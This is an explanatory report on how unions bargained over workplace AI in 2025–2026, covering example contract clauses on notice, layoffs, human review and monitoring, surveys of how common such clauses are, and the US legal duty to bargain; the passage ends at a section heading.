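# Worker organising against AI adoption, 2025–2026: union demands, agreements and the evidence on their effects

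## Why did AI become a bargaining issue, and how does bargaining work?

Labour unions negotiate with employers over pay, hours and working conditions, and since 2023 many have also negotiated over artificial intelligence (AI). They ask for notice before new AI tools arrive, limits on using them to replace or monitor people, and a role in the decision to adopt them. Few want to keep AI out of the workplace. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) found that American unions generally accept that AI may well raise productivity and benefit society, but want workers to have a say in where and how employers use it. The Teamsters' campaign against driverless trucks is one exception. Employers generally want to make these decisions alone, partly because the technology changes so quickly.

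Few union contracts mentioned AI before the Hollywood strikes of 2023. By the bargaining rounds of 2025 and 2026, unions in very different workplaces were commonly making demands about it.

- May to November 2023: Hollywood's screenwriters, joined in July by its actors, strike over streaming pay and AI.
- Summer 2025: The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) joins Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a $23 million AI training programme for teachers, as Mills Rodrigo reports.
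- 15 October 2025: The largest US union federation sets out eight principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- March 2026: President Trump unveils an AI framework that asks Congress to overturn state AI rules, to union protests described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).
- July 2026: The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*.
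- September 2026: MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement that gives unions at a large American health-care provider input into AI decisions.
- October 2026: Seven booksellers in Washington, D.C., ratify an AI clause, the subject of the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.
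- October 2026: Two Canadian unions bring AI terms to public-sector talks and meet employer resistance, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).
- October 2026: Unions at Yale University seek AI protections too, as Glesby (2026) reports in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*.

AI demands have spread partly because of a gap in American law. Bloomberg Government attributes the push for contract terms to lax federal oversight of AI at work, and quotes the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, complaining that without a law unions must proceed "contract by contract, court by court". Copying probably explains much of the rest. The AFT (2026) gives its local unions a template, updated in May, with terms on job security, workload and the right to audit AI systems. A local with no technology expert can use it to make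 such demands with almost no effort.

### From demand to contract

In the United States, a union usually gains the right to bargain when most of the workers in a bargaining unit choose it. A bargaining unit is the group of jobs that one contract will cover. At the bookshop Solid State Books, for example, the unit is seven jobs at one branch. Once chosen, the union represents everyone in the unit, including people who never join.

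Each side brings proposals when a first contract is due or an old one is about to expire. The Labor Heritage Foundation reports that staff at the national office of the United Food and Commercial Workers supplied Solid State's AI clause ready-made. The clause says AI may enhance the booksellers' work but may not replace or displace human labour.

American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but neither has to agree to anything, so a union's leverage rests largely on the threat of a strike. Union leaders normally ask members to authorise a strike before they need to call one. In September 2023, 98% of the members voting in SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, authorised a strike against video game companies. Most American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so the threat is strongest around the date a contract expires, and a union has much less leverage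 when an employer introduces a new tool mid-contract. Many public employees cannot legally strike at any time.

A deal the negotiators reach is tentative until the members ratify it by vote. The actors' 2023 deal passed with 78% in favour, on a turnout of 38%. Once ratified, a deal becomes a collective agreement, a binding contract that sets the unit's pay and conditions for a fixed term, three years in the bookshop's case.

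If the union thinks the employer has broken the agreement, it files a grievance, a formal complaint that the two sides first try to settle between themselves. If they can't, a neutral arbitrator hears the case and gives a binding ruling. Axios reports that unionised reporters at the news outlet Politico forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools introduced without the union's permission, and that management dismantled the tools. Arbitrators work from the text of the contract, so the exact wording of an AI clause matters a great deal. Solid State's clause seems to stop the owner from dismissing a bookseller in favour of software, but it is much less clear whether it stops the owner from leaving a vacancy unfilled.

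### Works councils and industry-wide bargaining

In much of Europe, workers also have a works council, which the employees of a workplace elect whether or not they belong to a union. The law gives the council rights to information and consultation, and sometimes the right to withhold consent, so it does not have to win these rights in a contract. It is usually the union, a membership organisation independent of any one employer, that bargains over pay and calls strikes.

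American unions mostly bargain with one employer, or even one site, at a time. In much of Europe, a union bargains with an association of employers for a whole sector, so rival firms end up with the same minimum terms. A single firm that agrees to adopt AI slowly may lose ground to competitors, whereas a sector agreement binds the competitors as well. *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that without sectoral bargaining even a large union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers. Hollywood is the nearest American equivalent, because one alliance bargains there on behalf of more than 350 production companies. This may help explain why agreements there included AI terms early.

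### How far AI has spread at work

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running workplace survey. About half (49%) said their employer had adopted AI in some form. The share of US businesses using AI is lower, at 25%, though it is above 60% in computing and publishing, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a tracker by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The two surveys' figures are compatible because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more of the people Gallup surveys.

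Most of this use is office work. In a mid-2026 Gallup survey, AI users' most common uses were writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%), while 16% used it for coding. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most have noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup also found that 65% of employees at firms with AI said it made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works.

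### What workers fear

The first reason AI became a bargaining issue is fear of job loss. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. But in most Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, only 3% to 4% thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The same research linked frequent AI use to more fear of displacement, except where management practices were well structured, so employers also have a reason to care how they introduce the tools.

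The layoffs so far are real but limited. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while building data centres added about 319,000 construction jobs. The cuts amount to about one job for every 700 American employees over three and a half years. Only about 1,200 of them came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), though marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology have all weakened. Such counts depend on what companies choose to announce. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a firm that stops hiring juniors never appears in the total, which makes the total an unreliable measure of harm.

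 Bloomberg Government cites research by the analytics firm Revelio Labs in which industries more exposed to AI lost an outsized share of entry-level jobs.

Monitoring is another fear. The AFL-CIO describes software that tracks bathroom breaks, scores workers on how much they smile and alerts managers when someone says "union". The federation also warns of deskilling, in which workers lose skills because a system takes over the parts of their job that need judgement.

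Writers and performers fear that employers will feed their work or likeness into AI and then need them less. Phillips's *What We're Reading* relays a case from the Tacoma News Tribune, where a reporter found a colleague's feature republished in choppy prose without the colleague's byline. The paper's owner, McClatchy, had put the feature through an AI tool that repackages articles for different audiences. The NewsGuild then made AI policy a centrepiece of its contract campaign.

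### Who has a contract

A contract clause protects only the workers the contract covers. In 2025, union contracts covered 16.5 million US employees, or 11.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). That total includes 14.7 million union members and 1.8 million non-members. Coverage is therefore a better measure here than density, the share of employees who are union members, which was 10.0%, half its 1983 level. The number covered was the highest in 16 years, according to *Union membership rose in 2025* by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, but the percentage barely changed.

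Coverage is uneven. It reaches 35.9% in education, training and library jobs, which account for a fifth of all covered workers, but is close to zero in the fields where people use AI most.

| Field | Daily AI use, August 2026 (Gallup) | Union coverage, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (coverage: computer and mathematical jobs) | 44% | 4.4% |
| Finance | 29% | 1.1% |
| Professional services (coverage: professional and technical services) | 24% | 2.0% |
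| All employees | 16% | 11.2% |

The categories do not match exactly, and the union coverage figures come from a small sample with October 2025 missing, but the gaps are too wide for small errors to matter. Office AI is spreading fastest among workers who have no union contract to which an AI clause could be added. Unions can still influence those offices through legislation, by setting an example or by recruiting there. An engineer and union member told Axios of a "large groundswell" of organising among technology workers, but this does not appear in the 2025 figures, which put coverage in computer jobs at 4.4%, compared with 4.7% in 2024.

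### What unions say they want

The AFL-CIO's principles begin with bargaining between labour and management over the adoption of new technology. If jobs are lost, the federation wants workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining. It wants a person to review automated decisions about hiring, pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal, and workers to be able to appeal against them. It also says that employers should disclose what data they collect and obtain consent, that professionals should be free to override an AI system without retaliation, especially where lives depend on it, and that developers should not train AI on creative work without permission and payment. The remaining demands, mostly of governments, are legal liability for harmful systems, civil rights protections, and a union role in public research and purchasing. None of these demands amounts to a ban, but the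 federation wants people to shape "how, when and if" new technology arrives, which leaves room for refusal.

Workers seem to like these ideas. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that more than nine in ten respondents backed most of the protections in a poll the federation released in May 2026. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588. An interested party paid for the poll, and near-unanimous support for "transparency" shows little about what people would give up to get it. Only 7% of those in work said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them, and 70% said it had not, but the 70% must include many people whose employer doesn't monitor them with AI. The finding that 94% would want to know is harder to dispute.

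### What employers say they need

Employers bargain for flexibility by seeking language, in the contract or a side memorandum, that confirms management's right to use technology, lawyers told Bloomberg Government. Adam Forman, of the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, said employers would then make the decisions about AI but would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects on the workforce. In this process, called effects bargaining, the union negotiates over the consequences of a decision, such as severance, but not the decision itself.

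A contract may run for three years, but AI tools change every few months, so a clause written around one product soon goes out of date. A duty to negotiate before every new release could also hold up routine software updates. This is a good argument against narrow or cumbersome clauses, but a weaker one against a general duty to give notice.

Bargaining over AI can also put a unionised firm at a competitive disadvantage. Union agreements cover only 6.8% of private-sector employees in the United States, so a firm that agrees to delay adopting AI will often face rivals that don't have to give anyone notice. If it loses customers to them, its workers may lose the jobs they bargained to keep. The risk is serious for a newspaper or a call centre and much smaller for a public school. A single firm with non-union rivals can face a real choice between competitiveness and workers' rights, although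 Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, rejects that choice as a false one.

Employers can also invoke the right to manage, the long-standing American custom that managers choose the equipment and methods and answer to the owners for the results. They can add that many employees already find AI helpful and that layoffs have been few. But if so few layoffs make a promise not to replace people with AI unnecessary, employers should also lose little by making it. They hesitate because the promise would still bind them if the tools became much better. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the wave of AI layoffs to come late. If that forecast is right, the promise matters a good deal to both employers and workers.

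## What do unions ask for, and how many contracts contain it?

AI clauses differ widely in how far they bind an employer. One may only require a manager to mention a new tool at the next meeting, while another may require the employer to keep workers on the payroll after software has taken over most of their work. Readers can judge a clause by what triggers it, what the employer must then do, and how the employer could avoid it.

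*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), from the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, is the source of many American examples. It collects technology terms from more than 175 agreements, found in a review of over 500. Unions have bargained over machines for decades, Kresge told the technology journalist Malone, and many contracts still refer only to "technology" in general. Newer ones increasingly set rules for particular tools. A clause about generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) may not cover a scheduling algorithm, but the general wording can lead to disputes over whether a software update counts as "technology".

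### Notice and bargaining

A notice clause obliges the employer to tell the union about a technology before introducing it, and usually to bargain. The mildest clauses require only discussion. Brown University's contract with its postdoctoral researchers, one of several the AFT has collected, commits the university "to notify and … discuss with the Union" AI policies that affect working conditions. Brown has to raise these policies at a regular meeting, but it doesn't have to reach agreement. The clause may not apply if a laboratory starts using a tool without a written policy.

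The animation studio Titmouse must give written notice if a job requires using generative AI. The employee can then ask for a consultation about doing the work another way, but the studio can still insist on generative AI. The studio may not have to give notice if the tool is officially optional, even when the deadlines are too tight to meet without it.

The 2023 contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters is much stronger, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, from the Center for American Progress. It covers "any meaningful change in equipment or materials" that alters the work or reduces the number of workers in a job category, whether or not the change counts as AI. UPS must notify the union well in advance and reach an agreement with it about the change. The word "meaningful" weakens the clause, because a company can introduce a large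 change as a series of small ones.

Even a vague duty to discuss AI can matter. *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, from the National Education Association (NEA), a teachers' union, describes a contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane that requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". Staff later declined to switch on new AI features in the colleges' teaching software because nobody had discussed them. This is the union president's account, but it is a rare example of a clause changing what happened at work. The college had wanted to delay bargaining until AI stopped changing so fast, which could have meant waiting indefinitely.

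Belgium has had a national rule of this kind since 1983, according to *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions. Belgian employers who invest in technology with significant collective effects must explain in writing what it is, why they want it and what its social impact will be, and then consult employee representatives. The rule also covers generative AI.

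### Bans on layoffs and downgrading

A job-security clause bars or limits layoffs, pay cuts or downgrading caused by a technology. To use one, a union must show both that a cut happened and that the technology caused it, and the cause is much harder to prove. The NEA gives the wording for Rowan College in New Jersey and the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, the AFT for Eastern Illinois University, and the booksellers' union, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), for Solid State Books. The table starts with the wording that looks hardest for a union to use.

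| Employer | Wording | What the union would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan College | "based solely upon the College's use of AI" | AI was the only reason for the cut |
| Eastern Illinois University | "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools" | Generative AI led straight to the cut |
| St. Paul schools | "immediate and foreseeable result" | The cut came soon after adoption, and managers could have predicted it |
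| Solid State Books | "as a result of the introduction, implementation, or expansion" of AI | AI was a real cause, perhaps among several |

Employers usually have more than one reason for a cut. Suppose a college buys an AI tutoring system in a year of falling enrolment and then cuts ten teaching posts. If the contract bans only layoffs caused "solely" by AI, the college would probably win the arbitration. The union would have a fair chance with Solid State's wording, and the outcome would be uncertain with "direct". The best evidence would be in the college's own files, so a layoff ban works much better alongside a duty to disclose. Heartland Community College in Illinois has accepted such a duty and must provide vendor contracts and information about a tool's likely effects on faculty roles if a joint committee asks.

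An employer can also cut jobs by attrition, leaving posts empty when people quit or retire. Eastern Illinois may not eliminate union positions "through layoffs", so it seems free to eliminate a vacant one. Solid State's ban may have the same gap, since it protects each "bargaining unit employee". NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* describes a tighter clause at the magazine *The New Republic*. AI may not lead to layoffs or lower pay there, and the magazine may not use it to fill vacant positions. Management could presumably still leave a post empty and spread the work among the remaining staff.

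Some contracts also limit cuts short of dismissal. The bookshop may not demote anyone or reduce their regular hours because of AI. This protection is valuable because a shop owner can save as much by cutting hours as by cutting staff. Rowan's contract also bars AI from reducing any member's "base workload". This sentence lacks the word "solely", so Rowan's teachers may be better protected against losing hours than against a reduction in their number.

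### Keeping the work inside the bargaining unit

Other clauses protect the work itself, regardless of who does it. At the City University of New York (CUNY), the instructor of record for every course, "regardless of modality, will be in an Instructional Staff title". The clause applies whenever a course is offered, and it is unusually easy to enforce because the union only has to show that a course has no instructor in such a title. It doesn't have to show what AI did or why someone lost a job.

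The university could still change the instructor's job, for example by having software mark essays or answer most of the students' questions while a human remained formally in charge. The clause also doesn't cover work outside the classroom. CUNY's union sought similar protection for professional staff such as advisers but failed to win it in 2025. Its president told NEA that the union would try again.

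Titmouse's contract keeps jobs that use generative AI under the union agreement, so the studio can't reclassify an animator as a non-union operator of an image generator. Using the tools doesn't affect an employee's pay, rights or credit, and the studio may not require anyone to write prompts that would displace covered workers. The UPS contract gives union members any new work that a technological change creates in place of their old work. These terms help while people are still doing the job, but if software does all of it, there may be no new work to claim.

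Staff at *The New Republic* may use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work", but not as the primary tool for creating that work. *More complex by the day* (Bauder, 2026) describes a practice at Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* that would probably break this rule. Some reporters there collect quotes and information, software writes the article, and a person edits the result. The editor, Chris Quinn, defends this as the best use of limited resources. A struggling newspaper might well get more local reporting this way, though the reporters lose the writing, which many of them care about most.

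### Human review

Human-review clauses cover decisions about workers, such as discipline and evaluation. In St. Paul, the schools may not discipline, involuntarily transfer or mark down an educator "solely on the basis of AI-generated data, metrics, or analytics". The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a head teacher who looks at the software's score, agrees with it and signs the form has arguably added a human judgement.

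The UPS contract is stricter, requiring the company to confirm a driver's behaviour by "direct observation or other corroborating evidence" before disciplining the driver over something its tracking systems recorded. A manager needs a second source, and a signature is not enough. The contract makes an exception for dishonesty, which does not include merely misremembering what the tracker shows.

Eurofound reports that the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr, under its agreement with the union 3F, is responsible for every decision its algorithms make and must explain and justify them. Workers can challenge a decision through Denmark's labour dispute system. This wider responsibility probably suits platform work better than an American-style ban on "solely" automated decisions, because an app may assign thousands of jobs that no manager reviews.

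Some contracts also give workers a say over their own use of AI. Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan decide when AI is appropriate in their work, and the university needs their written consent to reproduce their voice or likeness. Journalists at the Vermont news site VTDigger can take their names off articles and raise ethical objections to AI, according to *NewsGuild Members Strike Contract Gold at VTDigger*, from the NewsGuild's parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Kresge told Malone that some agreements protect employees from blame for an automated system's mistakes.

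A general demand for human oversight is harder to win and to define. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, management at *The New York Times* rejected or altered most of its journalists' AI proposals at a bargaining session in April, including one for human oversight of any use of AI. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Bauder that when a news site's chatbot answers readers' questions, it isn't clear whether a human has edited the replies. A clause would need to specify whether someone must approve each answer or only test the system beforehand.

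### Limits on monitoring and data

Monitoring clauses apply when the employer collects data about workers or uses it against them. Solid State, the bookshop that agreed to a strong layoff ban, conceded very little on monitoring. Its contract accepts electronic monitoring for "a variety of mission support purposes", including safety and security. The owner promises to respect privacy, for example when placing cameras, but this language gives the booksellers no right to see the recordings and no protection against discipline based on them.

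UPS may not use cameras that record inside the driver's cab, and may not discipline drivers on the basis of cameras that face outwards. Such terms go back even further in call centres, where the Communications Workers of America has over some thirty years negotiated limits on how many calls telephone companies may monitor and bans on using recordings to punish staff. CUPE, a Canadian public-sector union, has a bargaining guide with headings on impact assessments and on limits for high-risk systems.

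The usual way to get around a monitoring clause is to collect data for a permitted purpose and then act on it indirectly. For example, a supervisor who notices something on a security camera can start watching that employee and then cite only what they saw in person. Banning the camera prevents this, but banning only the use of its footage works only if the union can find out how the supervisor first became suspicious.

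### Retraining, redeployment and severance

Some clauses set terms for job losses caused by AI. The NewsGuild reports that newsroom contracts that allow AI to eliminate jobs provide for transfers with training, and for enhanced severance if people leave. If generative AI displaces members or changes their duties, Titmouse must apply the contract's terms on technological change, which include training at the employer's expense. An animator whose duties change can therefore claim training before losing a job. The main risk for workers is retraining for a role that doesn't exist.

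Employers seem to find severance the easiest of these terms to accept. When the investigative newsroom ProPublica rejected its union's AI demands, it offered larger severance packages in what it called the "unlikely event" of AI-related layoffs. Its spokesman told Bauder that the newsroom should not "freeze editorial decisions" for the years a contract runs. Severance terms still let the employer lay people off, at a cost it knows in advance.

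The new contract for food service workers at Iona University, near New York City, deals with redeployment. In August 2025 the university opened a dining hall with AI ordering kiosks and a shop that needs no checkout. According to UFCW's *Food Service Workers in New York Secure AI Protections With New Contract* (2026), the union found that automation often leads to arbitrary reassignments even where no jobs disappear, and that one reassignment sets off others across the campus. The union says the contract "codifies seniority protections". Seniority rules typically give the longest-serving staff first claim on the remaining posts and shifts. They don't preserve any posts, so the losses fall mostly on the newest employees.

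Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in a statement that Malone quotes that union efforts to limit AI will slow wage and economic growth. He urges unions to lobby instead for better public programmes for displaced workers. Severance and retraining clauses are the contract terms least open to this criticism, because they leave the employer free to automate. They also help workers now, whereas better public programmes depend on Congress.

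### Joint committees

Universities have mostly agreed to discuss AI with their unions. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* (2026), from the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education, describes AI terms at five four-year American institutions, all of which rely on labour-management committees or meetings. At Oregon State University, each side appoints half of a committee of at least six people, who should know something about generative AI. The committee meets "annually or as otherwise mutually agreed", though a vendor could release several versions of a product between annual meetings. Technology workers at *The New York Times* can call a meeting twice a year under their contract.

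Committees differ most in what they require of the employer. Heartland's committee reviews proposed AI tools and makes formal recommendations, with the right to documents mentioned above. Miami University in Ohio only has to discuss the union's concerns, and "may also consider" guidelines that the committee proposes. Both employers can go ahead with their plans whatever the committee recommends.

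A committee is still useful because it lets the two sides settle the rest of a contract before resolving a new and complicated subject, and they can bring in outside experts. But the National Center warns that a union may waive its right to bargain over a technology by agreeing to handle it in committee. Oregon State's union guarded against this by preserving its other bargaining rights in the same letter. Without similar language, a local that agrees to a committee could end up worse off than if it had no AI clause.

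The Faculty Alliance of Miami has asked for more in talks over a second contract. It wants a promise that generative AI will not replace faculty or librarians, according to its *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning*. Management's resistance has made AI a central sticking point.

### A share of the gains

Unions seem to ask for a share of the money from AI much more often than they get it. CJR reports that the *Times* journalists want part of the licensing revenue. The clause would be fairly simple to run, since a licensing payment has a date and an amount. The employer could still weaken it by bundling the licence with other services and assigning most of the price to those.

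Productivity gains are harder to share because AI's contribution is difficult to measure. If a support team answers 20% more questions after adopting AI, the union and the company can argue for months about how much of the improvement came from the software. Some contracts in the Berkeley inventory more simply bar employers from turning productivity gains into heavier workloads. Workers then receive their share as time or lower stress. A union strong enough to win more than this may prefer an ordinary pay rise, which needs no formula for dividing the gains.

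Unions can also offer cooperation as part of a wider deal. In Ireland's Public Service Agreement for 2024–2026, which also set pay, the unions agreed to "cooperation with change", including the use of AI to deliver services. Workers may be paid for accepting the technology in such a deal, even without a separate AI dividend.

### One chatbot under three clauses

A hypothetical company has a 50-person customer support team. It buys a chatbot that answers enough questions that 30 people can handle the rest. Each worker costs $45,000 a year. The workers have been there for four years on average, and 30% of the team leave voluntarily each year.

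Suppose a notice clause requires the company to finish bargaining before it switches the chatbot on, and bargaining takes three months. About four people leave during that time and the company doesn't replace them. It then dismisses about 16 more. During the talks, the union can ask for transfers, a trial period or severance. It has leverage because each month of delay costs the company up to $75,000 in lost savings.

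A company bound by a layoff ban can switch the chatbot on immediately but has to wait for people to leave before its staff shrinks, whereas a severance clause lets it dismiss 20 people at once. At $2,000 for each year of service, the rate that Las Vegas casino workers won in 2023, each would receive $8,000 for four years of service.

| Clause | People dismissed | Time until the team is down to 30 | Cost compared with cutting 20 jobs at once for nothing |
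|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, with three months of bargaining | About 16 | 3 months | About $200,000 in wages |
| Layoff ban | None | About 17 months | About $590,000 in wages |
| Severance | 20 | None | $160,000 in severance |

The team shrinks to 30 in every case, but the clauses change how quickly this happens and how much of the cost the company bears. Existing workers do best under the layoff ban, but people who might have applied for those 20 jobs gain nothing from any of the three clauses. To keep the team near 50, the union would need a term like *The New Republic*'s ban on filling vacancies with AI. The company would resist that term hardest, since it removes most of the reason to buy the chatbot.

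The result depends heavily on turnover. If only 10% of the team left each year, the layoff ban would delay the full saving for almost five years and cost about $2 million. A three-year contract would expire with about 36 people still on the team, and the union would have to win the ban again. Layoff bans are worth much more in a stable workplace, such as a university department, than in a call centre where people rarely stay long.

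The result could also depend on the contract's wording. If sales fell in the same quarter, the company might dismiss 20 people and blame the budget. The union would have a reasonable case under Solid State's wording, but probably not under Rowan's. If the chatbot only chose among prewritten replies, Eastern Illinois's clause on generative AI might not apply to it.

### How many American contracts have such terms

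No one keeps a complete count of AI clauses. The Berkeley inventory found technology terms in roughly a third of the contracts reviewed, but its purpose was to collect examples, so that share is a poor guide to how common such terms are.

The NewsGuild has one of the clearer counts for a single union. Its president told Bauder that 57 of its 283 American contracts (20%) mentioned AI in March 2026. In July he told Axios the number was 85 to 90, which would be about 30% if the total had not changed. That is fast growth for less than five months, though the union may have counted slightly differently each time. About 70% of its contracts still had no AI terms, even though the union has made AI a priority.

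The best evidence for the whole workforce is a survey in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez worked with the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,634 American union members whether their contracts contained any of six terms on automated management and surveillance. This means software that monitors workers or helps decide their schedules, tasks, pay or discipline. The terms were notice, an explanation of how the employer uses the data, limits on collecting it, access to it, a right to correct it, and a right to dispute decisions based on it.

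About 38% of members reported at least one of these terms. Notice was the most common at 23%, followed by an explanation at 18%, and 12% reported a right to correct data. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* to the survey shows that 18% of all members reported three or more terms, almost half of those who reported any, although Hertel-Fernandez calls such contracts quite rare.

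The more important figure is the 42% who didn't know whether their contract had such terms, because workers are unlikely to use a right to dispute an automated decision if they don't know they have it. The true share with such terms could be anywhere from 38%, if none of these members had them, to 80%, if all of them did, assuming everyone else answered correctly.

There is reason to doubt that they did. Among members who could date their last negotiation, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a term, against 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. One would expect the newer contracts to have more. The older group had only 158 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the gap arose because members had longer to learn about older contracts, since the pattern differs from term to term. That reason is only partly convincing,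 because the appendix shows the older group ahead on all six terms. Some old contracts may have good rules on cameras and call monitoring. Other members may be assuming that a contract they have worked under for years must cover the subject.

The differences between unions are also large. Among respondents, 55% of Service Employees International Union members reported a term, compared with 21% of AFT members and 18% of NEA members, the two teachers' unions that publicise many of the clauses described above. Respondents in finance and other professional services reported terms more often and those in education less often, but only 23 respondents worked in finance.

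Unions that prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have such a term in their contract, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. Both differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for members' sector, union and background. A credible strike threat plausibly helps to win a term, but members who prepare for a strike or sit in on bargaining also learn what is in the contract, so part of the difference may reflect their greater knowledge of it.

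The survey's most encouraging result is that members who reported a contract term scored 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale, after the same kind of adjustment, when asked whether they had meaningful input into technology at work. This result has a similar problem. The clauses may have given members that influence, or people who follow technology at work closely may be more likely both to feel influential and to have read their contract.

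### From the survey to all workers

Unions covered 11.2% of American employees in 2025. Applying this survey's 38% to that group gives a rough national estimate of about 4% of employees, or some 6 million people, with such a term. If everyone who answered "don't know" also had one, the share would be 9%.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that the 1.8 million people who are covered by union contracts but haven't joined a union would answer as members did, and it combines a survey from early 2025 with coverage for the whole year. It also relies on what people believe is in their contracts. Most importantly, it measures only terms on monitoring and automated management, so it counts someone entitled only to notice of a new tracking tool but leaves out a member whose contract bans AI layoffs without mentioning surveillance.

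Probably fewer than 4% of American employees are covered by an explicit AI clause. If only about three in ten NewsGuild contracts have one, the average across all unions is likely to be lower. Unions cover 11.2% of employees, so even a 30% average would put the share at 3.4%. The share must have risen since early 2025, but no plausible rise would bring such clauses to most workers at current union coverage.

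### Counts in Europe

Eurofound's 2025 article reports that 20% of service-sector unions had an agreement that addresses AI, but the data are from 2023. Between May and September that year, Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed unions affiliated to UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, for *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*. They received 148 responses from 32 countries, but the 20% is based on 90 answers, or about 18 respondents with an agreement. Another 69% had no such agreement and 11% didn't know.

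In the same survey, 42% said their union was already bargaining over AI, though Brunnerová and colleagues caution that this includes discussions short of formal bargaining. Data protection was the most common subject, perhaps because European privacy law already gave unions a basis for bargaining. The largest unmet demand was for a right to have automated decisions repealed, which some 68% wanted to bargain over but did not yet. Unions interested in AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true figures for 2023 may have been lower.

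Few collective agreements appear to have covered AI before 2025. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 agreements (about 6%) regulated new technology in 2023, and Eurofound says that fewer still may have dealt with AI specifically. In France, researchers found 242 company agreements that mentioned AI, and the proportion doubled between 2018 and 2023. More than a third of the French agreements on AI from 2017 to 2024 also mentioned employment, compared with about 4% of all company agreements, which suggests that jobs were a major concern from early on.

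A second round of research in 2025 found a clear increase in AI clauses, especially in Spain and Italy, according to WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), an interview with two of the project's organisers. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa attributes the increase in Spain to a national framework agreement that requires new contracts to address AI or digitalisation. The Italian clauses tend to name a technology, such as chatbots in contact centres, and set rules for it. Such specific rules should be easier to enforce than a general promise of consultation, but unions will have to update them more often.

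Employers can fairly point out that AI clauses are still rare. HR Policy Global's *Collective Bargaining and AI*, from an association of large employers, calls the European evidence "patchy, at best" and criticises Eurofound for stretching it. That criticism is reasonable about how common the clauses are, though Eurofound itself says that agreements in many countries don't directly address AI. Counting clauses also doesn't show whether employers keep to them. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation that supports the research, told WageIndicator that even the best agreement on AI is worthless if management ignores it.

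## Must employers bargain over AI, and what happens when they do not?

A unionised American company must almost always bargain over what happens to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Whether it must also bargain over the decision to adopt the AI is unsettled, because the two closest Supreme Court cases support different answers. A union can largely avoid the question if its contract has a good notice clause. Politico's journalists used such a clause to get rid of two AI products.

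### What the law requires

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private-sector workers, requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. Before changing one of them, an employer must negotiate until the two sides reach agreement or an impasse, meaning a genuine deadlock. At impasse, the employer can usually put its final offer into effect. If it makes the change sooner, the union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act.

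Other lawful subjects, such as which products a company sells, are permissive. Either side may raise them, but the other can decline to discuss them, and a union may not strike over them. If the decision to automate is permissive, an employer can refuse to discuss a proposal to restrict AI, but it must still discuss proposals on layoffs or severance, which are mandatory subjects.

A duty to bargain over automation would give the union time and information, but not a veto. An employer has to hand over relevant documents when a union asks for them during bargaining. A union that sees the forecast behind an AI purchase can at least propose a cheaper way to keep the work.

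### Two precedents that conflict

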